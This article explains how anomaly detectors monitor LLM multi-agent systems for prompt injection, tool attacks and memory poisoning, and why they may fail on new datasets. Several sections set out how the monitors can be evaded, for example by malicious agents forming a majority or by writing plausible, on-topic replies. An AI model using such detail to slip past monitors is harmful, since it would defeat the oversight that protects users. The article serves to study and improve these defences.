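# Why anomaly detectors for multi-agent AI systems may fail on datasets and attacks they were not trained on

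## What do these detectors do, and what does in-distribution training mean?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, each run by a language model, that exchange messages to complete a task. Each program, or agent, reads its instructions and any messages from other agents, then writes a reply. Many agents can also call tools, such as a web search, or consult a memory of earlier work. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of these systems. It counts a system as multi-agent if at least two participants can affect one another's outputs, even if they all run on the same language model. A single agent that samples several answers and picks one does not qualify.

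Agents that behave well alone can still fail as a group, because each reads what the others write. One defence is to monitor their conversation with an anomaly detector, a separate model that learns how agents normally behave and flags any agent that deviates. Its main attraction is that it might catch attacks nobody has seen yet. But researchers usually train and test it on the same dataset, so a good score may not carry over to other datasets or types of attack.

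### A group of agents as a graph

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu et al., 2025) discusses a multiple-choice question about where an aristocratic fox hunter named John might live. The sensible answer is England, and another option is New Hampshire. Suppose five agents answer the question. Four choose England, but an attacker controls the fifth, which argues for New Hampshire. Each agent then reads the replies it receives and answers again. If the fifth agent persuades two of the others, New Hampshire wins a majority vote by three to two, even though the attacker controls only one agent.

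Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread in *G-Safeguard*. In one test, every agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and answered questions from CSQA, a dataset of commonsense multiple-choice questions. At the start, 25% of the agents gave a wrong or malicious answer. This share rose to 48% after one round of discussion, 66% after two and 74% after three.

How far an error travels depends on which agents read each other's messages, so researchers describe the system as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge from agent A to agent B means that B reads what A writes. B's next reply depends on the question and all the messages it receives. The standard tests use four layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its reply to the next. A tree branches out from a root. A star has one central agent linked to all the others, which aren't linked to each other. A random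 layout places the links by chance. The DeepSeek-V3 figures above come from a star, where a misled central agent can pass the error to all the others at once, whereas in a chain the error has to move one agent at a time.

The same tests use three attack families, grouped by the route the attack takes. Prompt injection puts misleading text into an agent's instructions or input. A tool attack reaches the agent through one of its external tools, for example as an instruction hidden in the tool's output. Memory poisoning plants false records in an agent's memory or in the documents it consults.

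Each family of attacks has its own datasets. Wang and colleagues used CSQA, MMLU exam questions and GSM8K school mathematics problems for prompt injection, the InjecAgent benchmark for tool attacks, and PoisonRAG for memory attacks. Later work has largely used the same datasets. *INFA-Guard* (2026) uses all five, and *SAIGuard* (2026) uses InjecAgent and PoisonRAG in runs of eight agents with three attacks, one initial round of answers and three further rounds of discussion. Much of what researchers know about these detectors therefore comes from a few datasets.

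### Scoring agents and cutting links

After each round of discussion, the detector gives every agent an anomaly score, flags those with high scores, and cuts links so that the other agents no longer read the flagged agents' messages. The next round runs on the reduced graph.

G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, was an early detector of this type. Because a detector cannot calculate with raw text, G-Safeguard first turns each agent's replies into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. This list becomes the agent's node. It embeds the messages sent along each link in the same way, and these become the edges. Over several layers, a graph neural network then updates each node with information from the agents that send it messages, so each agent's numbers come to reflect those agents as well as its own replies. A final function converts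 these numbers into a probability that the agent is under attack.

When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it removes that agent's outgoing links. The agent keeps running, but the other agents no longer receive its messages. In the star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents, 29% of agents were wrong or malicious after three rounds with this defence, compared with 74% without it.

The cycle can contain an attack but not prevent one, which Wang et al. and Miao et al. both list as a limitation. The detector has nothing to score until an agent has replied, and by then an attacker may already control that agent. Yang et al. add, more generally, that a defence can act only on the information it can observe. A detector that reads replies will miss an attack that leaves the replies looking ordinary.

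### Training with and without attack labels

G-Safeguard is a supervised detector: it learns from examples that carry a label, normal or malicious. Wang and colleagues could supply the labels because they staged the attacks themselves, in conversations between agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Write *y* = 1 for an agent under attack, *y* = 0 for a normal one, and *p* for the probability of attack that the detector assigns. Training adjusts the detector to make the following penalty, known as cross-entropy, as small as possible on average:

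−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For an attacked agent, only the first term counts. The penalty is about 0.1 if the detector gives a 0.9 probability that the agent is attacked, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1, so training strongly discourages confident mistakes. Training also fits the detector to the attacks in the examples, because the penalty includes no reward for recognising other kinds of attack.

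Miao and colleagues object to this approach because real attacks are rare and disguised, which makes labelled examples hard to collect. Attacks also change, while a classifier of this sort usually learns to detect one specific type of malicious behaviour. They propose using unsupervised detectors instead, which train only on normal behaviour. Examples include BlindGuard and XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

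The reasoning behind such detectors is much older than language models. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, normal data follow a probability distribution with density *p*⁺, and an observation *x* is an anomaly when *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ *τ* for some small cut-off *τ*, meaning that *x* lies where normal data hardly ever fall. This definition does not involve attacks, so a detector with access to *p*⁺ could in principle catch any attack that makes an agent behave in a way normal agents hardly ever do, including an unknown attack, meaning one absent from its training data. In practice nobody knows *p*⁺, so the detector has to estimate it from a sample.

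The names for this kind of training vary between literatures. In general anomaly detection, "unsupervised" usually means that the training data have no labels and may contain a few undetected anomalies. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses "one-class" for the special case in which the developer assumes that all the training data are normal. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls the same case "novelty detection" or "semi-supervised anomaly detection". Ruff and colleagues find the latter name confusing and reserve "semi-supervised" for a large unlabelled dataset with a few labelled examples added.

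They also point out that training data that someone has confidently confirmed as normal are rather rare in practice. Researchers can easily overlook this in a simulation, because they get clean conversations by running the system without an attack. The operator of a live system would have to confirm that its past conversations were clean before training on them.

### AUROC, thresholds and ASR@3

AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is one of the two most common metrics in the published results. It measures how well a detector ranks cases, as the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores above a randomly chosen normal one.

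For example, suppose a detector gives two malicious agents scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three normal agents scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a malicious agent with a normal one. The malicious agent scores higher in every pair except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage, so 83 means 0.83.

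Deciding which agents to cut off requires a threshold, the score at or above which the detector raises an alarm, and AUROC does not provide one. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector in the example catches both malicious agents and wrongly flags one normal agent. If all five scores were halved, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the same threshold would catch only one of the two malicious agents. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem in their main tests by always flagging the three agents with the highest scores. This suits their tests because exactly three agents are under attack, but the operator of a real system would not know how many were.

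The other common measure is ASR@3 (attack success rate), the share of agents giving malicious or wrong output after three rounds of communication, so lower is better. If two of eight agents give a wrong answer after the third round, ASR@3 is 25%. Because it measures the whole group's output, it depends on much besides the detector. Miao and colleagues tested the same prompt injection on CSQA questions, in the random layout and with no defence, and ASR@3 was 42% when the agents used GPT-4o-mini and 75% when they used the weaker Qwen3-8B. ASR@3 can also stay above zero when detection is perfect. In the chain layout, G-Safeguard reached an AUROC of 1 on these questions and ASR@3 was still 19%, no doubt partly because agents also get questions wrong without an attack.

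If the group decides by majority vote, its final answer can still be right when three of eight agents are wrong. *INFA-Guard* therefore reports a second figure alongside ASR@3. For prompt injection and memory attacks, this figure is the accuracy of the majority vote.

### What can be new at test time

Every fair test uses examples that the detector did not train on. A test may also use a new attack family, a new dataset, or both, and a detector can handle one of these changes but fail at another.

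An in-distribution evaluation tests a detector on new examples from the same source as its training data. For instance, a researcher might shuffle one dataset, train on 80% of it and test on the rest. The test examples can be more similar to the training examples than they appear. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives a clear case of this, though it covers supervised detectors that check the inputs of single agents, not groups of agents.

 

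One of those detectors, PIGuard, was trained on 1,116 labelled emails, tables and code answers from the BIPIA benchmark, some with inserted attacks. It detected 97.9% of the attacks at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that the rate was still at least 95.1% for attacks that were absent from the training data. The same generator produced both halves of the benchmark and inserted attacks into the same kinds of content, so even the unseen attacks were in-distribution.

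A cross-attack evaluation tests the detector on an attack family absent from its training. For example, Miao and colleagues trained on prompt injection and tested on memory poisoning, using CSQA questions for both. In the standard test bed, the dataset often changes along with the attack, because tool attacks come only from InjecAgent. A researcher who moves from prompt injection to tool attacks also changes the questions, the tools and the normal agents' instructions, so a poor result may be due to the new attack or to any of these other changes.

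In a cross-dataset evaluation, none of the training data comes from the test dataset. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "pooled" and "cross-domain" tests. The pooled tests draw both training and test runs from one collection of 2,082 runs. The cross-domain tests train on runs with one set of tools and test on runs with another.

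An unsupervised detector is trained without attacks, so every attack is unknown to it, even in an in-distribution evaluation. A good score there is evidence that it can do without attack labels. But the normal agents in that test come from the same source as the normal agents in training, and normal agents differ a great deal between datasets. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, a normal agent in the CSQA tests is told to work with others on a multiple-choice question, while a normal agent in the InjecAgent tests is an assistant with a range of external tools and a user's name and email address. A detector that learned normality from the CSQA agents could flag the InjecAgent agents as anomalous even when there is no attack.

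Training data can also determine the threshold at which a detector flags an agent. The detector in *SAIGuard* learns to reconstruct agents' states and flags an agent as suspicious when the reconstruction error is large. Its thresholds come from the errors on benign training conversations. The method uses no attack labels, but both its model of normal behavior and its thresholds depend on the same training data.

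Live systems will drift away from that data. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) points out that they take on new agents, tools and kinds of task, so legitimate behaviour changes as well as attacks. Ruff and colleagues warned that, in anomaly detection generally, learning a model of normal data can be problematic if the normal data change. Related work on labelled records of single agents shows signs of this effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that an in-distribution advantage had disappeared by the time about half of the tools were new. Training without attack labels removes a detector's dependence on known attacks but not its dependence on the training data, and how much of its performance survives when normal behaviour differs from what it learned is an open question.

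## How does a detector learn from normal behaviour alone?

Clean conversations contain no attackers, so a detector trained on them has no examples of what to flag. It also can't easily estimate *p*⁺, the distribution of normal data, because an embedding has hundreds of numbers and the training sets are small. Developers therefore train it on a substitute task that needs no attack labels, such as compressing an agent's data and then rebuilding it. *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024), a survey of methods for finding unusual nodes in graphs, calls this a proxy task. The task helps only if attackers score differently from normal agents, so each method assumes something about how anomalies differ from normal cases.

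BlindGuard learns to separate real replies from artificially damaged ones, while XG-Guard learns to match agents with the conversation they took part in. After training, both score an agent by comparing it with the rest of its group.

### How BlindGuard describes an agent

BlindGuard first passes each agent's reply through SentenceBERT, a ready-made language model that turns text into an embedding, *x*. Miao and colleagues kept SentenceBERT frozen, meaning that training never changes it, because adjusting a language model during training would take much more computation.

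For each agent, BlindGuard then joins three lists of numbers: the agent's own embedding, a weighted average of the embeddings of the agents linked to it, and the average embedding of the whole group. The group average is the same for every agent in a conversation, so it can't distinguish between agents on its own, but it gives the detector a reference point. Attackers linked mainly to each other may resemble their neighbours but still differ from the group as a whole. In a test on PoisonRAG, detection became clearly worse when Miao and colleagues removed either the neighbour average or the group average, and worst when they removed both.

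A small neural network, the encoder, turns the three lists into a single new list, *z*. Training changes only the encoder in BlindGuard, and aims to make normal agents' lists similar to one another and different from other agents' lists. BlindGuard measures how similar two lists are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when they are treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

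### Artificial anomalies

To learn what to keep apart, the encoder needs something that isn't normal. Miao and colleagues considered it too difficult and costly to write fake malicious replies, so they damage embeddings instead. In each clean conversation, they pick some of the agents at random and replace each one's embedding *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *α*‖*x*‖ · *ε*/‖*ε*‖

Here *ε* is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the vertical bars stand for length. Dividing *ε* by its length leaves only a direction, and every direction is equally likely. Multiplying by *α*‖*x*‖ then makes the shift *α* times as long as the original embedding. Miao and colleagues use *α* = 0.8.

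Adding the shift turns the embedding by only about 39°. A random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to a list of hundreds of numbers. With 384 numbers, a common size for embeddings, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.05 above or below zero. The original and the shift therefore form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths 1 and 0.8, and the damaged embedding is the long side. Its length is √(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 1.28, so its cosine similarity to the original is 1/1.28 ≈ 0.78, which corresponds to the 39° angle.

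Miao and colleagues tried five values of *α* in the random layout. The similarities in the second column follow from the same triangle.

| *α* | Similarity of damaged embedding to original | AUROC, prompt injection (CSQA) | AUROC, memory poisoning (PoisonRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 52.4 | 61.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 75.1 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 62.7 | 68.9 |

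When *α* is 0.03, the damaged embeddings are almost identical to the originals, so the encoder has little to learn from. At 10 they are almost pure noise, and the encoder probably learns little about subtler differences by separating them from real replies. Miao and colleagues conclude that the exact value matters little. Their results support this between 0.3 and 0.8, but they tested no values between 0.8 and 10. Measuring AUROC requires labelled attacks, so an operator without them couldn't repeat the comparison to choose *α* for a new system.

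BlindGuard damages the embeddings before it calculates the neighbour and group averages, so the damage affects those averages too, as a real attacker's reply would. The training program labels each agent according to whether it damaged that agent's embedding. Because of these labels, Miao and colleagues call the next step supervised contrastive learning, even though no real attack is involved.

For two agents *i* and *j* with the same label, the penalty is

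−log [ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) + Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/*τ*)) ]

where *s* is the cosine similarity between two agents' lists *z*, and *k* runs over the agents with the other label. The constant *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the penalty. Suppose that *τ* = 0.5, that two normal agents have a similarity of 0.9, and that three damaged agents each have a similarity of 0.7 to the first of them. The penalty is about 1.10. If the encoder pushes the three damaged agents away until their similarity is −0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.17. Averaged over all such pairs, this draws normal agents together and drives the damaged ones away from them. It also draws the damaged agents towards each other, since they share a label.

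Miao and colleagues decided against training an ordinary classifier to separate normal from damaged agents because artificial anomalies differ from real attackers, and a classifier might fit the artificial ones too closely. The contrastive penalty may reduce this problem, but it relies on the same artificial anomalies. An agent that argues for New Hampshire instead of England shifts its embedding in a direction related to meaning, whereas random noise has no such direction and may produce an embedding that matches no sentence an agent could write. The encoder could therefore learn partly to recognise noise, which real attacks don't contain.

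Miao and colleagues dispute that BlindGuard depends on this kind of noise. They call their artificial anomalies "semantics-aware" and argue that they are closer to real attacks than plain random noise is. But in their formula, only the size of the shift depends on the reply, and its direction is random. They accept that an attacker could escape detection by writing replies close enough to normal ones.

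### Scoring an agent against its group

When BlindGuard monitors a live conversation, it adds no noise. It calculates *z* for each of the *N* agents and gives agent *i* the score

*s*(*i*) = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

An agent's score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents, including itself. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score.

Suppose that three of eight agents are malicious and all push the same wrong answer. Let the similarity be 0.9 between two agents on the same side and 0.5 between agents on opposite sides. Each agent's similarity to itself is 1. The average similarities are:

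- for a normal agent, (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/8 = 6.1/8 ≈ 0.76;
- for a malicious agent, (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5)/8 = 5.3/8 ≈ 0.66.

The scores are therefore −0.76 for normal agents and −0.66 for malicious ones. BlindGuard correctly ranks the three malicious agents as the most anomalous because their scores are higher.

Now suppose that five agents are malicious and three are normal. The calculation is the same with the roles swapped, so the normal agents get −0.66 and the malicious ones −0.76. If BlindGuard cuts off the three agents with the highest scores, it removes every normal agent and leaves only the attackers. With four agents on each side, all eight get the same score, about −0.71. The score measures only which agents are in the minority, so it finds attackers only while they are outnumbered. Detection in the first round or two is especially important because attackers can persuade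 other agents during the discussion.

Attackers are also harder to find when they agree with each other. If the three malicious agents had each pushed a different answer, with a similarity of 0.5 to every other agent, their average similarity would have been only 0.56 and they would have stood out more.

Even when attackers are in the minority, a detector that looks for unusual agents can miss malicious ones and flag normal ones. Miao and colleagues examined a case in which agents estimated the chance that a student would have to hand in his homework the next day. BlindGuard made two kinds of error, and in both the style of a reply affected the score more than its purpose did. It missed some malicious agents that stayed on the subject and raised plausible objections, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It also flagged some normal agents that set out their calculation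 in an unusual format or added an assumption of their own.

### XG-Guard and the theme of a conversation

XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also compares agents with their group, but it examines their replies in more detail. An embedding of a whole reply can hide a few important words, such as a request for someone's personal details in an otherwise ordinary answer. XG-Guard therefore uses frozen SentenceBERT to embed both the whole reply and each of its tokens (words or word fragments).

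XG-Guard builds the sentence-level representation with a graph neural network, which mixes in information from an agent's neighbours. It then adds the agent's own embedding back, because too much mixing could make an attacker look like the normal agents around it. For the token-level representation, XG-Guard adds the embedding of the whole reply to each token's embedding, then adds information from the neighbours in a similar way.

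XG-Guard averages the sentence-level representations of all the agents in the current conversation to get a sentence theme, and makes a token theme from their tokens. An agent gets a high sentence score if its reply is far from the sentence theme, and a high token score if its tokens are on average far from the token theme. Because the themes come from the current conversation, normal agents discussing fox hunting don't have to resemble normal agents discussing algebra.

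Comparing an agent with the average of its group is very similar to averaging its comparisons with every agent in the group. If all the representations have length 1 and XG-Guard compares them by their inner product, which the paper mentions as an option, the two calculations give the same number. In the example with eight agents, normal agents would again get 0.76 and malicious ones 0.66. A malicious majority would therefore cause the same error in XG-Guard, because the theme would describe the attackers. The paper explicitly assumes that most agents in a conversation are benign.

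The training task also uses themes. XG-Guard pairs the agents in a clean conversation with their own theme, which makes a positive pair, and with the theme of another randomly chosen conversation, which makes a negative pair. If *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ are the strengths of the two matches on a scale from 0 to 1, training reduces the penalty

−[log *m*⁺ + *w* log(1 − *m*⁻)]

where *w* sets the weight of the negative pairs. An agent that answered the fox-hunter question should match the theme of that conversation and not, say, the theme of a conversation about kitchen equipment.

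The negative pairs stand in for attacks, on the assumption that a malicious agent departs from the intended conversation. Like BlindGuard's noise, they are an imperfect substitute. They represent an agent that suddenly starts asking for private data better than one that argues for a wrong answer. The agent that defends New Hampshire, for example, is still talking about where a fox hunter might live, so it is much closer to the theme than an agent from another conversation would be.

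XG-Guard has to combine the sentence and token scores, and a simple average can fail. A few striking words from an attacker can pull the token theme towards the attack, and normal agents then appear to be the ones that deviate. To correct for this, XG-Guard first puts both sets of scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then calculates

final score = sentence score + covariance × token score

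The covariance is positive when the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose the covariance is −0.8, and an attacker has a sentence score of 1.5 but a token score of −1.2 because its words have distorted the token theme. Its final score is 1.5 + (−0.8 × −1.2) = 2.46, which makes it stand out clearly, whereas a simple average would be only 0.15.

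*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* reports an AUROC of 99.56 for the full method on tool attacks in the tree layout. The AUROC fell to 90.67 without the token scores and to 48.27, slightly worse than chance, with a simple average of the two scores. The token scores therefore helped in this test, but only with the correction. However, the correction relies heavily on the sentence scores. If the sentence scores rank the agents wrongly and the token scores rank them correctly, the covariance is again negative and XG-Guard reverses the correct scores.

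### Three older methods: DOMINANT, PREM and TAM

Tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard compare them with three detectors designed for other kinds of graph, such as citation networks and social networks.

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced DOMINANT. Its encoder compresses the graph, one decoder rebuilds the links, and another rebuilds each node's features (*A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, 2021). A node's score is a weighted sum of the errors in its rebuilt links and features, on the assumption that anomalies are harder to rebuild than normal nodes.

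*PREM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each node's features with the average features of its neighbours, excluding the node itself. It learns to give a node a high similarity to its own neighbourhood and a low similarity to other nodes and their neighbourhoods. A node's anomaly score is the negative of its similarity to its own neighbourhood. The method assumes that normal nodes resemble their neighbours while anomalies don't, and that anomalies are rare enough for training to treat every node as normal.

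*Truncated Affinity Maximization* (Qiao and Pang, 2023) trains a detector called TAM to increase the similarity between linked nodes, after removing many of the links between very dissimilar ones. A node's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to its neighbours, so the nodes least like their neighbours score highest. Qiao and Pang assume that normal nodes strongly resemble each other, whereas anomalies resemble their neighbours much less because there are countless ways to be abnormal.

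These assumptions are less convincing for groups of agents. In a social network, people often choose whom to connect with, so links can provide information about the people they join. In the standard tests with agents, the researcher fixes the links in advance, and an attacker changes an agent's messages but not who reads them. DOMINANT's error in rebuilding the links may therefore contain little information about an attack. Miao and colleagues similarly object that most unsupervised graph detectors look for unusual connections, while malicious agents differ mainly in what their messages mean.

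Anomalies are also much more common among agents. Pan and colleagues tested PREM on five graphs with 2,708 to 19,717 nodes, and 3% to 6% of the nodes in each were anomalous. When three of eight agents are malicious, the share is 37.5%. Three agents that all argue for the same answer also resemble each other, contrary to what Qiao and Pang expect of anomalies.

Comparing agents only with their neighbours can be especially misleading in a star. Suppose again that three of eight agents are malicious, with the same similarities as before, and that one of the three is at the centre. Each outer agent's only neighbour is the central agent. Normal outer agents have a similarity of 0.5 to it and malicious ones have 0.9, so a score based on similarity to neighbours ranks all five normal agents as more anomalous than the attackers. BlindGuard's score avoids this mistake because it compares each agent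 with the whole group, where most agents are still normal.

### What comes from training and what comes from the conversation

Part of each detector stays fixed after training, and the rest is recalculated for every conversation. BlindGuard's encoder stays fixed, while its average similarities are recalculated. In XG-Guard, the graph neural networks that produce the sentence and token representations stay fixed, while the themes and the agents' distances from them are recalculated.

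This division matters when the detector runs on a new dataset. If every agent starts writing about an unfamiliar subject, the group average shifts too, so agents that agree can still score as normal. But the encoder doesn't adjust, so if it learned to ignore a feature that didn't matter in the training conversations, it will still ignore that feature where it does matter.

Detectors that score agents by how well they can reconstruct them have less of this flexibility. *SAIGuard* adds an incoming message to a simulated copy of the group and uses a graph neural network to spread its effect. It then measures the reconstruction error for each agent and for the whole group. It learns what is normal during training, so attackers don't count as normal just because they are in the majority. However, harmless agents in a new setting could all produce large errors.

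A detector can also depend on its original dataset in a less visible way, through its training settings. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* reports a weight *w* that ranges from 0.00001 to 0.0001 across datasets, and a separate learning rate for memory attacks on CSQA. An operator with a new dataset would have to choose such settings again, possibly without any attacks to test them on.

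Miao and colleagues removed BlindGuard's encoder and applied the same scoring formula directly to the SentenceBERT embeddings. This version isn't trained on agents' conversations and doesn't use the links between agents in its scores. The table lists the AUROC of both this version and the full BlindGuard on CSQA questions, so readers can judge how much the trained part contributes.

| Attack and layout | Untrained SentenceBERT | BlindGuard |
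|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, chain | 67.56 | 80.00 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 67.56 | 74.67 |
| Prompt injection, star | 66.22 | 85.78 |
| Prompt injection, random | 77.78 | 75.11 |
| Memory poisoning, chain | 72.89 | 73.78 |
| Memory poisoning, tree | 71.44 | 72.89 |
| Memory poisoning, star | 71.56 | 76.44 |
| Memory poisoning, random | 74.67 | 75.56 |

The untrained version did slightly better than the trained one against prompt injection in the random layout, although Miao and colleagues describe it as consistently worse. Training added about 12 points against prompt injection in the chain and about 20 in the star, but less than 1.5 points against memory poisoning in three of the four layouts. The results have no error margins, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

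Much of BlindGuard's ability to rank agents on these questions therefore comes from a general-purpose embedding and a comparison within the group, neither of which depends on the training conversations. The encoder's contribution is most at risk on a new dataset. Every result in this comparison comes from CSQA, so we can't tell from it whether an encoder trained on one dataset would still improve on plain SentenceBERT when the questions, tools or instructions change.

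## Why might training on one dataset not carry over to another?

BlindGuard's encoder can improve on plain SentenceBERT in a new setting only if what it learned from its training conversations still holds there. Research on graph anomalies has mostly assumed this. In *A Survey of Generalization of Graph Anomaly Detection*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) define the conventional task as learning to score nodes, links or graphs, with training and test data drawn from the same dataset. They conclude that such detectors generalise poorly to other graphs. Performance can suffer even when the training and test data are parts of the same graph.

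Security researchers encountered this problem long before language-model agents existed, in intrusion detectors that monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors when academics had published so many. Part of their answer was the closed-world assumption, under which a developer collects examples of one class and treats everything else as the other. Detectors trained on normal traffic rely on this assumption when they treat anything unfamiliar as an attack. This is safe only if the training data cover every kind of normal traffic, and normal traffic is far too varied for that. Sommer and Paxson added that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new.

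Groups of agents, like computer networks, can behave in ways that the training data does not cover. A detector can fail on a new dataset for at least five reasons, which lead to different errors.

### Normal behaviour differs between datasets

The most direct cause is that normal behaviour changes, as it does between the CSQA and InjecAgent agents, and the detector raises false alarms. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a normality shift. Its example is a detector trained on laptops and smartphones in a graph of electronics products and later applied to drones and smart glasses.

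BWGNN, a graph neural network trained with labelled anomalies, performed worse on all five datasets it was tested on when the test data included kinds of normal node that were missing from training. The datasets were unrelated to language-model agents. In a plot of the network's internal representations for one dataset, the unfamiliar normal nodes overlapped heavily with the anomalies. A proposed explanation is that training data contain few anomalies and few kinds of normal node, so the network learns to recognise too narrow a range of nodes as normal.

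Anomaly scores also rose for familiar normal nodes, even though their own features hadn't changed. The network uses information from a node's neighbours, so an unfamiliar neighbour can make a familiar node look anomalous. The more unfamiliar neighbours a node had, the more its score rose. Scores rose somewhat even for nodes with no unfamiliar neighbours, which suggests that the effect spreads across several links. XG-Guard and G-Safeguard also use information from neighbours. If the same effect occurs in groups of agents, adding one legitimate agent of a new type could cause false alarms about the agents that read its messages.

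### A new attack looks normal

A detector misses an attack that leaves the features it measures close to their normal values. For instance, *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* explains that embedding-based detection fails when malicious and normal messages have similar embeddings.

Different types of attack disturb different features. An agent hijacked through a tool may ask for someone's home address, which changes the subject of its reply. An agent with a poisoned memory may give a fluent, on-topic answer that is false. A detector that has learned to rely on changes of subject would catch the first attack and probably miss the second.

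Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better features are not enough to fix detectors that use the features of a supervised classifier. Such detectors treat distance from the training data as a sign that an input came from a different source. But an input of a new kind can land close to the training data, and an ordinary one can land far away. They argue that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch.

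### How a ranking can reverse

To see what happens when normal behaviour and the attack both change, suppose a detector reduces each agent's behaviour to one number. In the training dataset, normal agents' numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacked agents' numbers follow the same curve centred on 3. The detector's anomaly score is the number's distance from 0, and it raises an alarm when the score is above 2. It flags about 5% of normal agents and 84% of attacked ones.

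In a new dataset, normal agents have a mean of 1.5 and a different attack has a mean of 0.5. The last row of the table shows the result of both changes, and the two rows above it show the result of each change alone.

| Situation | Normal mean | Attack mean | False alarms | Attacks detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | 0 | 3 | 5% | 84% | 0.97 |
| Only normal behaviour changes | 1.5 | 3 | 31% | 84% | 0.86 |
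| Only the attack changes | 0 | 0.5 | 5% | 7% | 0.54 |
| Both change | 1.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.28 |

Either change alone leaves the AUROC above 0.5, but together they reverse the ranking, so a random attacked agent scores lower than a random normal one 72% of the time. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the detector flags a larger share of normal agents than of attacked ones at every threshold. An operator could flag the lowest scores instead, but would need labelled attacks from the new dataset to know that the ranking had reversed.

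Network intrusion detectors have also failed on traffic more recent than their training data. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, trained ten existing detectors on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on later traffic. On data from 2014 and 2015, where attacks made up 1% of the traffic, all ten had an AUROC below 0.5, which is chance level. The best had 0.496 and the worst, an autoencoder, had 0.19. The autoencoder scores cases by reconstruction error, as DOMINANT and SAIGuard do.

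Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute the reversal to attackers deliberately making their traffic resemble normal traffic. Normal traffic may well have changed over those years too, and the AUROC figures can't show how much each change contributed.

### The detector learned the wrong thing

The other three causes lie in the training itself. One is the gap between artificial anomalies and real attacks, which Miao and colleagues acknowledge in BlindGuard. BlindGuard creates its artificial anomalies by adding random noise to all the numbers in an embedding. With 384 numbers, only about 5% of the shift's length (1/√384) typically lies along any single direction, such as one that separates a sincere objection from a manipulative one. This trains the encoder very little to detect a change in that direction alone, so BlindGuard may miss a real attack that makes only that change.

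XG-Guard uses the theme of another conversation as a substitute for attacks in training, and how much that theme differs also depends on the dataset. In CSQA, two conversations often have quite different subjects, so the mismatch is obvious. In a system that handles the same sort of customer complaint all day, the themes would be nearly identical, and training on them would teach the detector something quite different. A detector trained on CSQA may be poorly prepared for attacks in the complaint system, where a malicious agent could stay on the usual subject.

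A detector can also learn cues peculiar to its training dataset, because supervised training favours any feature that separates the labelled classes, even one unrelated to attacks. If every malicious instruction in the dataset follows one template, the detector can learn to recognise the template. It will then score well on an in-distribution evaluation, where the attacks use the same template. On another dataset it will miss attacks worded differently, and it may flag harmless agents that use similar phrases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found such cues, including generator templates and fixed attack strings, in two benchmarks of single-agent records.

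An unsupervised detector trains only on normal replies, so it can't learn the wording of attacks. But it can learn an incidental feature of those replies. For example, if they all state the chosen option first, the detector may flag harmless agents that state it last.

The fifth cause is an input that takes values never seen in training. Suppose a detector stores a list of numbers for each tool in its training data, plus one list for "unknown tool". No training example contains an unknown tool, so training never fits that list to any data. The detector still uses the list to compute its score when an agent calls a new tool.

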